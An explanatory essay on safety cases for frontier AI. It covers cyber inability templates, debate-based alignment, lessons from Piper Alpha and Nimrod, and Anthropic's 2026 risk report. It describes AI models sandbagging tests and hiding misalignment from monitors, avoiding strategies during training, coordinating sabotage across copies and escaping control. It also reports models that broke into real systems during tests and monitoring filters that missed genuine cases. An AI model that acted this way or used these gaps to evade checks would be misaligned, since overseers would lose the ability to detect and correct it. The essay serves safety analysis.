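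2. **Known and novel attacks.** The claim splits into one about conventional attacks and one about attacks unlike any seen before. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks the developer promises to watch for them, revise the case and, if necessary, take the model offline.
3. **Risk models.** Each risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model helps a technical non-expert to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. The developer needs to examine at least the easiest ways of causing harm. If the model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones.
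4. **Proxy tasks.** Real attacks are not available as tests, so the developer uses security puzzles known as capture-the-flag challenges. People at different skill levels also attempt them, which gives a score for the model to stay below.
5. **Evaluation.** The developer measures how well people do with the model's help and how well the model does as an agent. The results must show that it doesn't raise an attacker to the next level of skill.
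6. **Elicitation.** The developer shows that the tests brought out the model's full ability. Testers should try better prompts, add tools and fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks) until more effort brings little improvement. They also need evidence that the model isn't "sandbagging", or failing on purpose.

The argument from failed tasks to low risk follows this list in reverse order. The developer has to show that the model failed because it lacked the ability, that a model without this ability can't give real attackers much help, and that the analysis hasn't missed an easier route to serious harm. Goemans and colleagues list defeaters at each stage. Testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on. Volunteers in an experiment may lack a real attacker's motivation. A government may have better training data than the testers, and some methods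 of attack are secret.

Some side-claims have no evidence. For example, the template assumes that weak testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons a model's score might be too low.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found that the branch on novel attacks connects its evidence directly to its claim, with no argument between them. The missing argument matters because evidence that the developer would notice and respond to a novel attack doesn't establish that the model poses no unacceptable risk of one. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could happen faster than the response, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

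Google DeepMind used the same type of inference in its published inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which outside reviewers assessed. The developer argued that the model would need both situational awareness and stealth equal to that of the most skilled people to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, and that tests showed it lacked them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) rates the tests as moderate evidence that the model lacked these abilities on the chosen tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use.

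The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires so much stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had hidden anything. This was an accident, not sabotage, but it shows how much damage one change can do when ordinary checks fail. If a model can cause severe harm without the ability being tested, even a perfect test of that ability can't establish that the model is safe.

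### Cyber skills since 2024

In 2024, Buhl, Sett and colleagues also used an inability argument to illustrate a safety case for a current model. AISI considered capability tests sufficient for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because models lacked the abilities needed to cause them.

The strongest models have since passed the template's threshold for cyber attacks. AISI's *Are AI evaluations keeping pace with agent performance on cyber tasks?* reports that they frequently complete apprentice-level tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on expert-level tasks of 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview.

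These tasks are separate puzzles, but a real attack needs many steps, so AISI also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences than earlier ranges and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

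AISI had turned off the cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could do with the models. But an inability argument has to hold without safeguards, so it is no longer credible for these models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre describes the advance in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

A model that succeeds at the test tasks isn't necessarily an unacceptable risk, since the tasks are only proxies. But the developer can no longer check only the easiest risk models. To continue with an inability argument, it would have to examine harder attacks one by one. Otherwise it has to argue from safeguards or trustworthiness.

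Weaker models can still fail the tests, but a failure may be less informative than it seems. AISI warns that tests with standard limits on how long an agent can work may underestimate what models can do. Goemans and colleagues also point out that nobody can recall a model whose weights are public, so a safety case for such a model has to anticipate better tools and methods. The tests have also become riskier. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents acted against real people in a test.

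### An alignment case based on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues sketch a trustworthiness argument for a system that could cause serious harm. Their example is an agent that does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results. The agent is slightly better than people at the work, so people can't reliably judge its answers and reward only the good ones.

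Debate is a proposed way of training such a system. In one version, a "prover" breaks its answer into smaller claims, and an "estimator" gives each a probability. A model that imitates human judges then judges one of the smallest claims, and the prover and estimator receive rewards based on that judgment. The rules are meant to make honesty the best strategy.

A full debate would explore every argument and counterargument, with a judge at the end of each path. This would take far too long, so a real debate follows only one path, in the hope that good debaters foresee where the others lead. Similarly, one game of Go between strong players gives some evidence of which moves were best, even though it is only one of many possible games.

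The safety case has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps this fraction below a limit $\varepsilon$.
4. A system with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

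Mathematical proofs would support parts of the first two claims. They would be theorems about an idealised game, so the developer would still need evidence that the trained networks play it as the theorems assume. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues identify several assumptions that nobody has yet justified:

- **Exploration.** A model might avoid trying a strategy during training so that the training doesn't reinforce it. The developer needs a guarantee that this hasn't happened, and nobody knows how to get one.
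- **Hidden flaws.** A dishonest debater might win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. The new debate rules are meant to prevent this.
- **Stability.** Those rules work only if small changes in the probabilities don't change the final answer. The sketch has no evidence for this. Without stability the system should return no answer, which is safe but not useful.
- **Human judgement.** Random mistakes by judges should cancel out over training, but shared biases won't.

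The fourth claim also depends on how errors are distributed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run has 100 actions, the error rate is 1 per cent, and sabotage takes five bad actions in one run. If errors are independent, the chance of five or more in a run is about 1 in 300. But a scheming system could make five errors in one run out of every five and none in the others. Its average error rate would still be 1 per cent, but sabotage would succeed in a fifth of runs. In the sketch, the agent's environment is reset after each run to prevent coordination, but Buhl, Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

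The argument applies only in low-stakes settings, where a few errors can't cause a disaster. The company's database doesn't qualify if one command can erase it permanently, but it comes much closer if there are backups that the agent can't reach. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. For now, it is mainly useful for identifying what researchers would have to prove or measure.

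### Tying the model to its setting

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, argue that work on frontier models concentrates too much on what a model can do and too little on where people use it. The group is based at the University of York, and BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". They divide a safety case into four linked modules, drawn in GSN:

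| Module | Main question | For the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Are the benefits, risks and limits on people's freedom shared fairly? | Do customers bear the risk while only the company benefits? |
| System | Is the whole system safe in its setting, including when it leaves its normal conditions? | Do the gate, staff and backups work together? |
| Purpose-specific model | Does a model trained for one job meet the safety requirements of that job? | Is a model fine-tuned on the company's tasks safe enough? |
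| General-purpose model | Which of the model's abilities are dangerous anywhere, and what limits them? | What can the model's developer show? |

A medical example shows how the modules connect. Researchers trained a model to recommend treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One hazard is a sudden change in the dose of a drug used to raise blood pressure. Doctors had made such changes in 3 per cent of 2,160 past decisions, while the model recommended them in 35 per cent. The researchers retrained the model with a penalty for large changes, which reduced its rate to 8 per cent. That is still more than twice the doctors' rate, but identifying the hazard led directly to a change in training and a way to measure the result.

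A developer can't do this for every use of a general-purpose model, because it doesn't know them all. Habli and colleagues therefore accept that some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, need attention whatever the setting. They suggest that safety design may have to focus on how people use the model. This division of work is sensible, but it depends on developers giving customers the evidence for the last module. Without that evidence, the company would have to leave the module marked as "undeveloped", which GSN allows.

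Feakins and colleagues, also at York, add that safety cases for frontier AI start too late. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. Developers of frontier models mostly test a finished model and argue that they found nothing unacceptable. The comparison is fair, but AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, as Lee and colleagues note, so they can't specify those abilities in advance as an engineer specifies a wing.

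### Cases that change

Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) observe in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* that engineers typically use a safety case to approve a design, although systems change once they are in use. People update a dynamic safety case throughout the system's life, and *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* illustrates this with an example from aviation. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, connect safety measurements to specific parts of the case, so operators can see which claims a new result affects.

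For the company, suppose a later drill finds that staff approve 20 in 1,000 harmful requests instead of 5. With the 4.5 in 1,000 attempts that get around the gate, the gate now fails 24.5 times in 1,000. The expected losses become

$$10 \times 0.0245 \times 0.05 \approx 0.012 \text{ a year}.$$

This is above the limit of 0.01, so the top claim no longer holds, and the company has to improve the approvals or restrict the agent. If the model's provider releases a new version instead, the theorem about the gate still holds, but the 3,000 clean tests were of the old model, so the company has to repeat them.

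A safety case should state in advance what would make it invalid. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends this especially for inability arguments, because they depend on a model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are working to improve. Google DeepMind's approach assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level, which requires a good forecast of progress.

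AISI's forecasts show how hard this is. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over six months, the length would grow by a factor of 1.7 at the first rate and 2.4 at the second. A developer that tested twice a year and based its safety margin on the first estimate would have made that margin too small.

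Lee and colleagues propose software that updates the safety case automatically after each design change or test, a second tool for outside assessors to check it, and a shared registry of approved versions. This would help a company keep up with frequent releases. But Barrett and colleagues warn that AI-generated documents can look coherent even when nobody responsible for the decision understands them. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain the case, predict how the system will behave and say what would change their minds.

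Updating also can't undo harm that has already happened. In Barrett and colleagues' robot example, if the company has to take the coding agent down, some of the agent's code may already be running in robots that customers have bought. Switching off the agent doesn't change those robots.

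## Have safety cases made other industries safer, and do the lessons carry over?

Writing and updating a safety case takes staff time that the invented company could spend on better backups. Whether that time is well spent depends partly on what safety cases have achieved in industries that already require them.

### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Leaking gas exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry.

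Wilkinson, who helped regulate the North Sea industry after the disaster, writes in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that Cullen recommended safety cases because detailed rules could never have kept up with offshore technology and platforms differ too much for one set of rules. A government committee had noticed similar problems in other workplaces in the 1970s. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reports that the committee found that rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and that many were out of date by the time they took effect.

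Regulations made in 1992 required offshore operators to write safety cases. The operator chooses the controls and argues that they are enough, and the regulator challenges the argument. British safety law generally expects operators to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Cullen also wanted to keep some fixed rules, and the government agreed.

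### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of reconnaissance aircraft built in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) attributes the fire to fuel that leaked onto a very hot pipe, in a part of the aircraft that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

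BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* and concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he listed what had gone wrong. About 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with when officials signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint presentation. Hardly anyone at the aircraft's base knew it existed. It had cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, and the people involved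 widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Many gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, or described an old aircraft as it was designed rather than as it had become. A witness at Cullen's earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had made a similar complaint, that auditors checked paper trails rather than what people did.

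Even so, Haddon-Cave called the method "invaluable" and wanted to keep it. He recommended shorter documents, written in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also recommended renaming them "risk cases" to stop their writers from assuming the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave noted at the time that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, but Feakins and colleagues report that it considered and rejected risk cases.

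### Attempts to measure the effect

Neither disaster shows whether safety cases reduce accidents overall. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and the best-known critic of safety cases, claimed in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that some industries that adopted them, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that the claim has no source and that published North Sea data don't support it. But those data begin in the late 1990s, several years after the rules changed, so they can't be used to compare accident rates before and after the change.

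Disasters are also too rare to show quickly whether safety cases work. In an invented example, if safety cases halved the rate of platform disasters from one every 20 years to one every 40, the chance of 20 years without a disaster would rise from 37 to 61 per cent. Twenty years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that safety cases work. Minor injuries are more common, but Wilkinson points out that their rate is a poor guide to the risk of a major accident.

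In 2003, the consultancy Vectra reviewed the literature on Britain's safety case rules. Wilkinson quotes its finding of "good support" for the view that the rules improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. Views were mixed on whether safety culture had improved, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

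NASA has funded more systematic work on assurance cases, which can also address properties other than safety, such as security. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) presented twelve examples of their use. In *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), the same researchers tried to establish what would count as success. They extracted seven claims from the literature, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and that they make responsibilities clearer.

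*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) points out that this work relied on interviews and on literature with very little systematic evidence. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins work at the University of York, where much of the method was developed, but they call the overall evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". Few safety cases are public, and hardly any company would pay to assure the same system twice so that researchers could compare the results. Most other safety activities lack good evidence too, so Habli and colleagues think the useful question is when safety cases work better than alternatives such as detailed standards.

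Graydon (2020), in *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, proposed testable claims of the form "this kind of argument gives this person more of this benefit than that alternative". Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that such claims leave out the type of system and its setting. They also want to know how any benefit comes about. If safety cases help mainly because engineers learn about their system while writing them, having software write them could remove the benefit.

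### Confirmation bias

Leveson mainly criticizes safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. The method presumes that a system is unsafe, but managers usually ask the person writing the case to show that it is safe. At the invented company, an engineer who needs to show that staff approve at most 5 in 1,000 harmful requests might test staff only with obviously harmful ones, which would make the results look good without anyone lying.

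Leveson prefers a process that regulators prescribe, and argued on a safety engineering mailing list that engineers who must follow fixed steps don't choose what to tell the regulator (Leveson, 2014). Wilkinson objects that prescriptive rules also rest on a claim that anyone who follows them will be safe. No one yet knows which steps would justify that claim for general-purpose AI.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) accepts part of the criticism, because it requires a good safety case to examine why the system may be unsafe. Wilkinson relies more on a strong regulator to challenge the case. But on the same mailing list, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that regulators tend to adopt the mindset of the people who present the evidence. Peter Ladkin, also on the list, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs for the US regulator don't have the same problem, which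 is a fair question but assumes that they don't.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving some people the job of arguing against the safety case. The team that wrote the case starts by looking for defeaters, for example by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Colleagues who had no part in writing it then do the same, followed by outsiders, and the team revises the case after each round. The paper compares this to a trial, in which the biases of the prosecution and the defence partly cancel out. It also cites an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

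Challenging a safety case works better when the challengers can see the evidence, but an AI developer controls what outsiders can see of its models. The Nimrod aircraft's safety case had an independent adviser and still failed. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. Challengers can probably reduce the bias, but the effect is hard to measure.

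### Putting a number on confidence

After the challengers have finished, managers still have to decide how confident to be in the argument. This confidence is separate from the risk. "At most 0.01 permanent losses a year" is a claim about the company's database, and "80 per cent confident" describes how strongly the managers believe it.

The company's case rests on five claims about the inputs to its event tree and two side-claims, and all seven have to be true. Suppose its engineers are 95 per cent sure of each. If the claims are independent, the engineers can multiply their confidence in them:

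$$0.95^7 \approx 0.70.$$

They can also add up the doubts, which gives a lower limit that holds even if the claims are related:

$$1 - 7 \times 0.05 = 0.65.$$

Barrett, Fox and colleagues calculated how much confidence the top claim would merit in a seven-part fragment of the cyber inability template. The fragment concerns whether a developer could detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within a week. They used illustrative confidence levels of 60, 90 and 80 per cent for the three main steps and assumed some doubt about the side-claims. Multiplying the confidence levels gave 20 per cent confidence in the top claim, while adding up the doubts gave zero. To be 95 per cent sure of the top claim, they would need to be about 99.3 per cent sure of each of the seven parts. They think that level would be extremely difficult to reach for any of them, and the fragment is only a small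 part of the full case.

These calculations also make a more thorough case look weaker. If the company writes down an eighth assumption and is 95 per cent sure of it, the combined confidence falls from 70 to 66 per cent, even though the argument depended on that assumption all along. Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett, Fox and colleagues used, lets assessors raise the result by hand to allow for this, but that makes the number more subjective.

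Researchers have proposed more elaborate methods, some using Bayesian networks and others using Dempster–Shafer theory, which separates disbelief from lack of knowledge. For example, if the company has tested its backups thoroughly and found that they fail half the time, it has strong evidence both for and against relying on them. If it has never tested them, it has no evidence either way. A probability of 50 per cent could describe both situations, but Dempster–Shafer theory gives them different values.

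Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposals and reproduced the original examples for ten. They then changed the inputs or the argument to see whether the results still made sense, and found some implausible results for nine proposals. Most proposers had offered only an example in which the answer looked reasonable. Graydon and Holloway found empirical assessments of only two of the techniques.

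One of the proposals calculates confidence in software as a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in its proof. This average could mislead. Suppose the company is certain that the proof about its gate is correct and that the specification is wrong because it omits overwritten records. With equal weights, the average is 50 per cent, although a correct proof of the wrong specification gives no assurance that records are safe.

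Graydon and Holloway conclude that these techniques need further validation, for instance through controlled experiments or historical studies, before anyone uses them to help decide whether an argument justifies putting a critical system into service. Barrett, Fox and colleagues still recommend assessing confidence, mainly because the process improves the safety case even when the final number is unreliable. In Assurance 2.0, assessors check the logic before they calculate anything. An unresolved defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the top claim, so the company's 70 per cent figure has no support until the company deals with the overwritten records.

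They also recommend common guidelines for assessing confidence and a role for outsiders in finding defeaters. To save time, they suggest starting with defeaters that are likely to prove correct, would seriously damage the argument and take little effort to investigate. They tested a procedure in which language models play the experts who estimate probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but not necessarily accurate. In the cyber risk study by Murray and colleagues, a language model and human experts sometimes disagreed widely.

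### What the AI version leaves out

Buhl et al. and Clymer et al. justify safety cases for AI partly by pointing to their use in hazardous industries. Feakins et al. reply that this reasoning works only if AI developers adopt those industries' methods. In an established safety case, engineers identify hazards at the start, try to remove them, reduce the risk from the rest, and record who accepted the remaining risk. They continue this work until the system is retired. Feakins et al. argue that AI safety cases give too little attention to the steps before and after release.

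They illustrate the fuller approach with an argument that an AI system won't have a catastrophic impact. The argument addresses two hazards: deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training or testing while pursuing other goals, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, it covers controls during development, at release and afterwards.

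For weapons, their reasoning starts with the training data, which contains relevant information that developers can't remove completely. Training with human feedback can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, but imperfectly. Developers can also use deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, along with side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

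For deceptive behaviour, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming in tests from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. They suggest that a developer might accept the remaining risk. But the models may have recognised that they were being tested, so a risk owner couldn't be sure how much risk remained. The case study draws on published research rather than results for one model, so it shows how to organise a safety argument but doesn't establish that any model is safe.

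Some established ideas also fit AI poorly. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to make the risk infinite, and they propose the ALARP principle as a solution. The principle doesn't solve the problem, because if the harm is infinite, no cost of preventing it is disproportionate. The developer would need to set a finite value on the harm or a limit on its probability.

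Their main criticism is still persuasive, because decisions about training data and model design are hard to reverse by the time of release. However, the record of established safety cases supports their argument less well than they suggest. Ibrahim Habli, one of the three authors, also co-wrote the paper that called the evidence for safety cases poor.

### Safety cases or risk reports

Barrett, Fox and colleagues identify a problem that established practice may not solve. The cyber inability template relies on monitoring to catch unforeseen attacks. If the monitoring might be too slow, Assurance 2.0 requires an assessment of the remaining risk, which nobody can do for an unforeseen harm. They suggest that developers may instead have to argue that the people and systems exposed to the harm could withstand it.

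Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research wants developers to publish risk reports, which assess how dangerous their models are, rather than safety cases. Like Leveson, he worries that researchers who set out to argue that a model is safe will think less clearly about whether it is. Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers should collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that a proper safety case is a way to organise it. Dillon Bowen and colleagues object that safety cases let a developer stop testing once it has one compelling argument. Feakins and colleagues think this misreads British military practice, in which safety work continues after release.

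Experts also disagree about how much effort safety cases deserve. Joshua Clymer, who led the work on the four families of argument, expects safety cases to help mainly by making researchers think more clearly, but he prefers risk reports for now because they take less work and are more politically acceptable. Greenblatt doubts that companies could make strong safety cases for very capable models within about four years, or that they would stop development if they couldn't. His colleague Buck Shlegeris thinks safety researchers pay too much attention to situations in which companies or governments would accept burdensome safety measures.

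Much of this disagreement depends on what happens when a safety case fails. An offshore operator must satisfy a regulator, so a weak argument can lead to better controls. If an AI developer will release its model anyway, a report on the remaining dangers is more useful to everyone else than an unconvincing argument that the model is safe. The invented company is more like the offshore operator, because its managers can refuse to give the agent access to the database.

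## How does a developer argue that its most capable models are safe?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, regularly publishes risk reports that give reasons for each rating. In one section of the 186-page August 2026 edition, the company argues, claim by claim, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by working against the people who use them.

### From a commitment to a recommendation

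The reports began with a trial run in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer. They estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that these models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the pilot and found its evidence reasonably complete and its reasoning mostly clear.

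Regular reports followed in February 2026, when Anthropic adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the changes from earlier versions, which had implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, although a footnote let it relax its standards if competitors had lower ones. Those versions also committed the company to write an "affirmative case", explaining how it had made the risks acceptable, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher.

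Version 3 contains neither commitment. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that any developer whose models could carry out serious sabotage "should make a strong argument" that those models won't. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it unilaterally because, if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. It does promise to require such an argument of itself, and to delay development as needed, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

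Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months in place of its old commitments. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. Williams and Freund object that the company is still evaluating itself. But they also think the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could have triggered very costly measures or a pause.

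The first company-wide report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February. In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

### The argument in August

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's models as of 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which Anthropic's staff use heavily for their own work.

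Anthropic calls a model's internal processing misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The processing must also be able to influence the output. This definition excludes honest mistakes and careless code, which matters for the invented company because a coding agent can delete a table by mistake.

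The argument considers eight pathways to catastrophe, which fall into four pairs:

- **Weakening safety research:** the model quietly makes less effort on it, or sabotages particular projects.
- **Helping later models:** it hides backdoors in code, or poisons the data used to train its successors.
- **Escaping control:** it copies its own weights to outside computers, or runs unnoticed inside Anthropic's systems.
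- **Causing harm elsewhere:** it undermines research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

Anthropic then divides misalignment in two ways. It is known if there is reason to think it exists, and otherwise unknown. It is pervasive if it would appear across many kinds of input, and context-dependent if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. For each kind, the risk is a product of three factors:

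$$\text{risk} = P(\text{it occurs}) \times \text{expected harm if it occurs} \times \text{share of the harm not prevented}.$$

Anthropic supports the factors with words instead of numbers:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | high, since examples exist | low (Claim 2) | low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | very low (Claim 3) | no rating | somewhat low (Claim 6) |
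| Unknown and context-dependent | low, combined with harm (Claim 4) | see previous column | low (Claim 5) |

Two more claims deal with what the table omits. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz accepts that the three kinds add up to the total, but only because Anthropic defined them that way, and he doubts that anyone can measure the factors. He also questions the line between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. A model might be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, which is a narrow condition that tests would miss. It would then behave well in every test and badly in much of its real work, so calling the problem "context-dependent" would make it sound milder than it is.

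### What depends on Claim 1

Claim 1, which the table omits, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. By this Anthropic means the ability to deliberately undermine its methods for checking and controlling them. Such a model could plan something harmful without revealing the plan in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. It could also disguise harmful actions as routine ones, or take them so rarely that nobody noticed.

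In Clymer and colleagues' terms for safety cases, Claim 1 is an inability argument, Claims 2 to 4 mostly concern trustworthiness, and Claims 5 and 6 concern control. Both of the latter groups depend on Claim 1. Anthropic infers that severe misalignment is unlikely partly because it has not seen any, and it expects to stop the harm partly because it would notice the attempt. Neither reason holds for a model that can hide what it is doing. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

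This is the same kind of problem as the stolen credential that disabled both the approval gate and the backups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that Claim 1 is false:

| | Chance of unknown pervasive misalignment | Chance that Anthropic fails to prevent the harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 true (90 per cent) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 | 0.02 per cent |
| Claim 1 false (10 per cent) | 1 in 20 | 9 in 10 | 4.5 per cent |

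Weighting the two products by 90 and 10 per cent gives a total of about 0.47 per cent. Averaging each factor separately and then multiplying the averages would give only 0.16 per cent. About 96 per cent of the total comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is false, so the total depends mainly on how probable that is. Anthropic's only estimate is that strong covert capabilities are "unlikely".

Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now. The evidence is that the models do badly on tests of the necessary skills, such as reasoning without writing it down and disguising their actions. But a model that recognised these tests might fail them on purpose. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its argument, that the models may have stronger covert capabilities and more evaluation awareness than it believes.

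Other tests leave doubt about what the models can do. Before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The tests measured software and research skills rather than concealment, but they show how quickly a model can become too capable for the tests that an inability argument needs.

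### What finding nothing is worth

If a developer looks for misalignment and finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on $d$, the probability that the search would have found misalignment if it existed. If the search never raises a false alarm, a clean result multiplies the odds of misalignment by $1 - d$. The odds fall to a tenth of their earlier value when $d = 0.9$, and to half when $d = 0.5$. If the model can hide its misalignment from the search, $d$ is close to zero and the odds hardly change.

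Events in the summer of 2026 gave some indication of how large $d$ was for one kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic was testing its models' cyber skills in environments built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet.

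Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

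The models broke into real systems during test runs that Anthropic could read, and one incident went unnoticed for about seven months even though the models had not needed to hide anything. The larger search is much better evidence than the first, and it found the known incidents again, which is a useful check on its sensitivity. But it can't show how often the search would miss a model that was trying to avoid it. Because these were test runs, the delay in noticing the incident doesn't directly measure how well Anthropic monitors its staff's everyday use of the models.

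This everyday monitoring is central to Claim 5. For harm that Anthropic could reverse, the argument is that a model would have to try many times, many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, the monitors would detect at least one, and staff would then stop the harm. If the monitors had an independent 1 in 8 chance of catching each attempt, for example, they would have a 93 per cent chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts. They would usually miss a model that tried only once, but waiting for a good opportunity is one of the skills that the models lack, according to Claim 1.

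The monitors are Claude models, and people see only the warnings that pass further automated filters. According to Mowshowitz, these filters cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests they discarded most of the genuine cases. He adds that a warning would have to stand out from the milder misbehaviour that Anthropic already knows about and tolerates.

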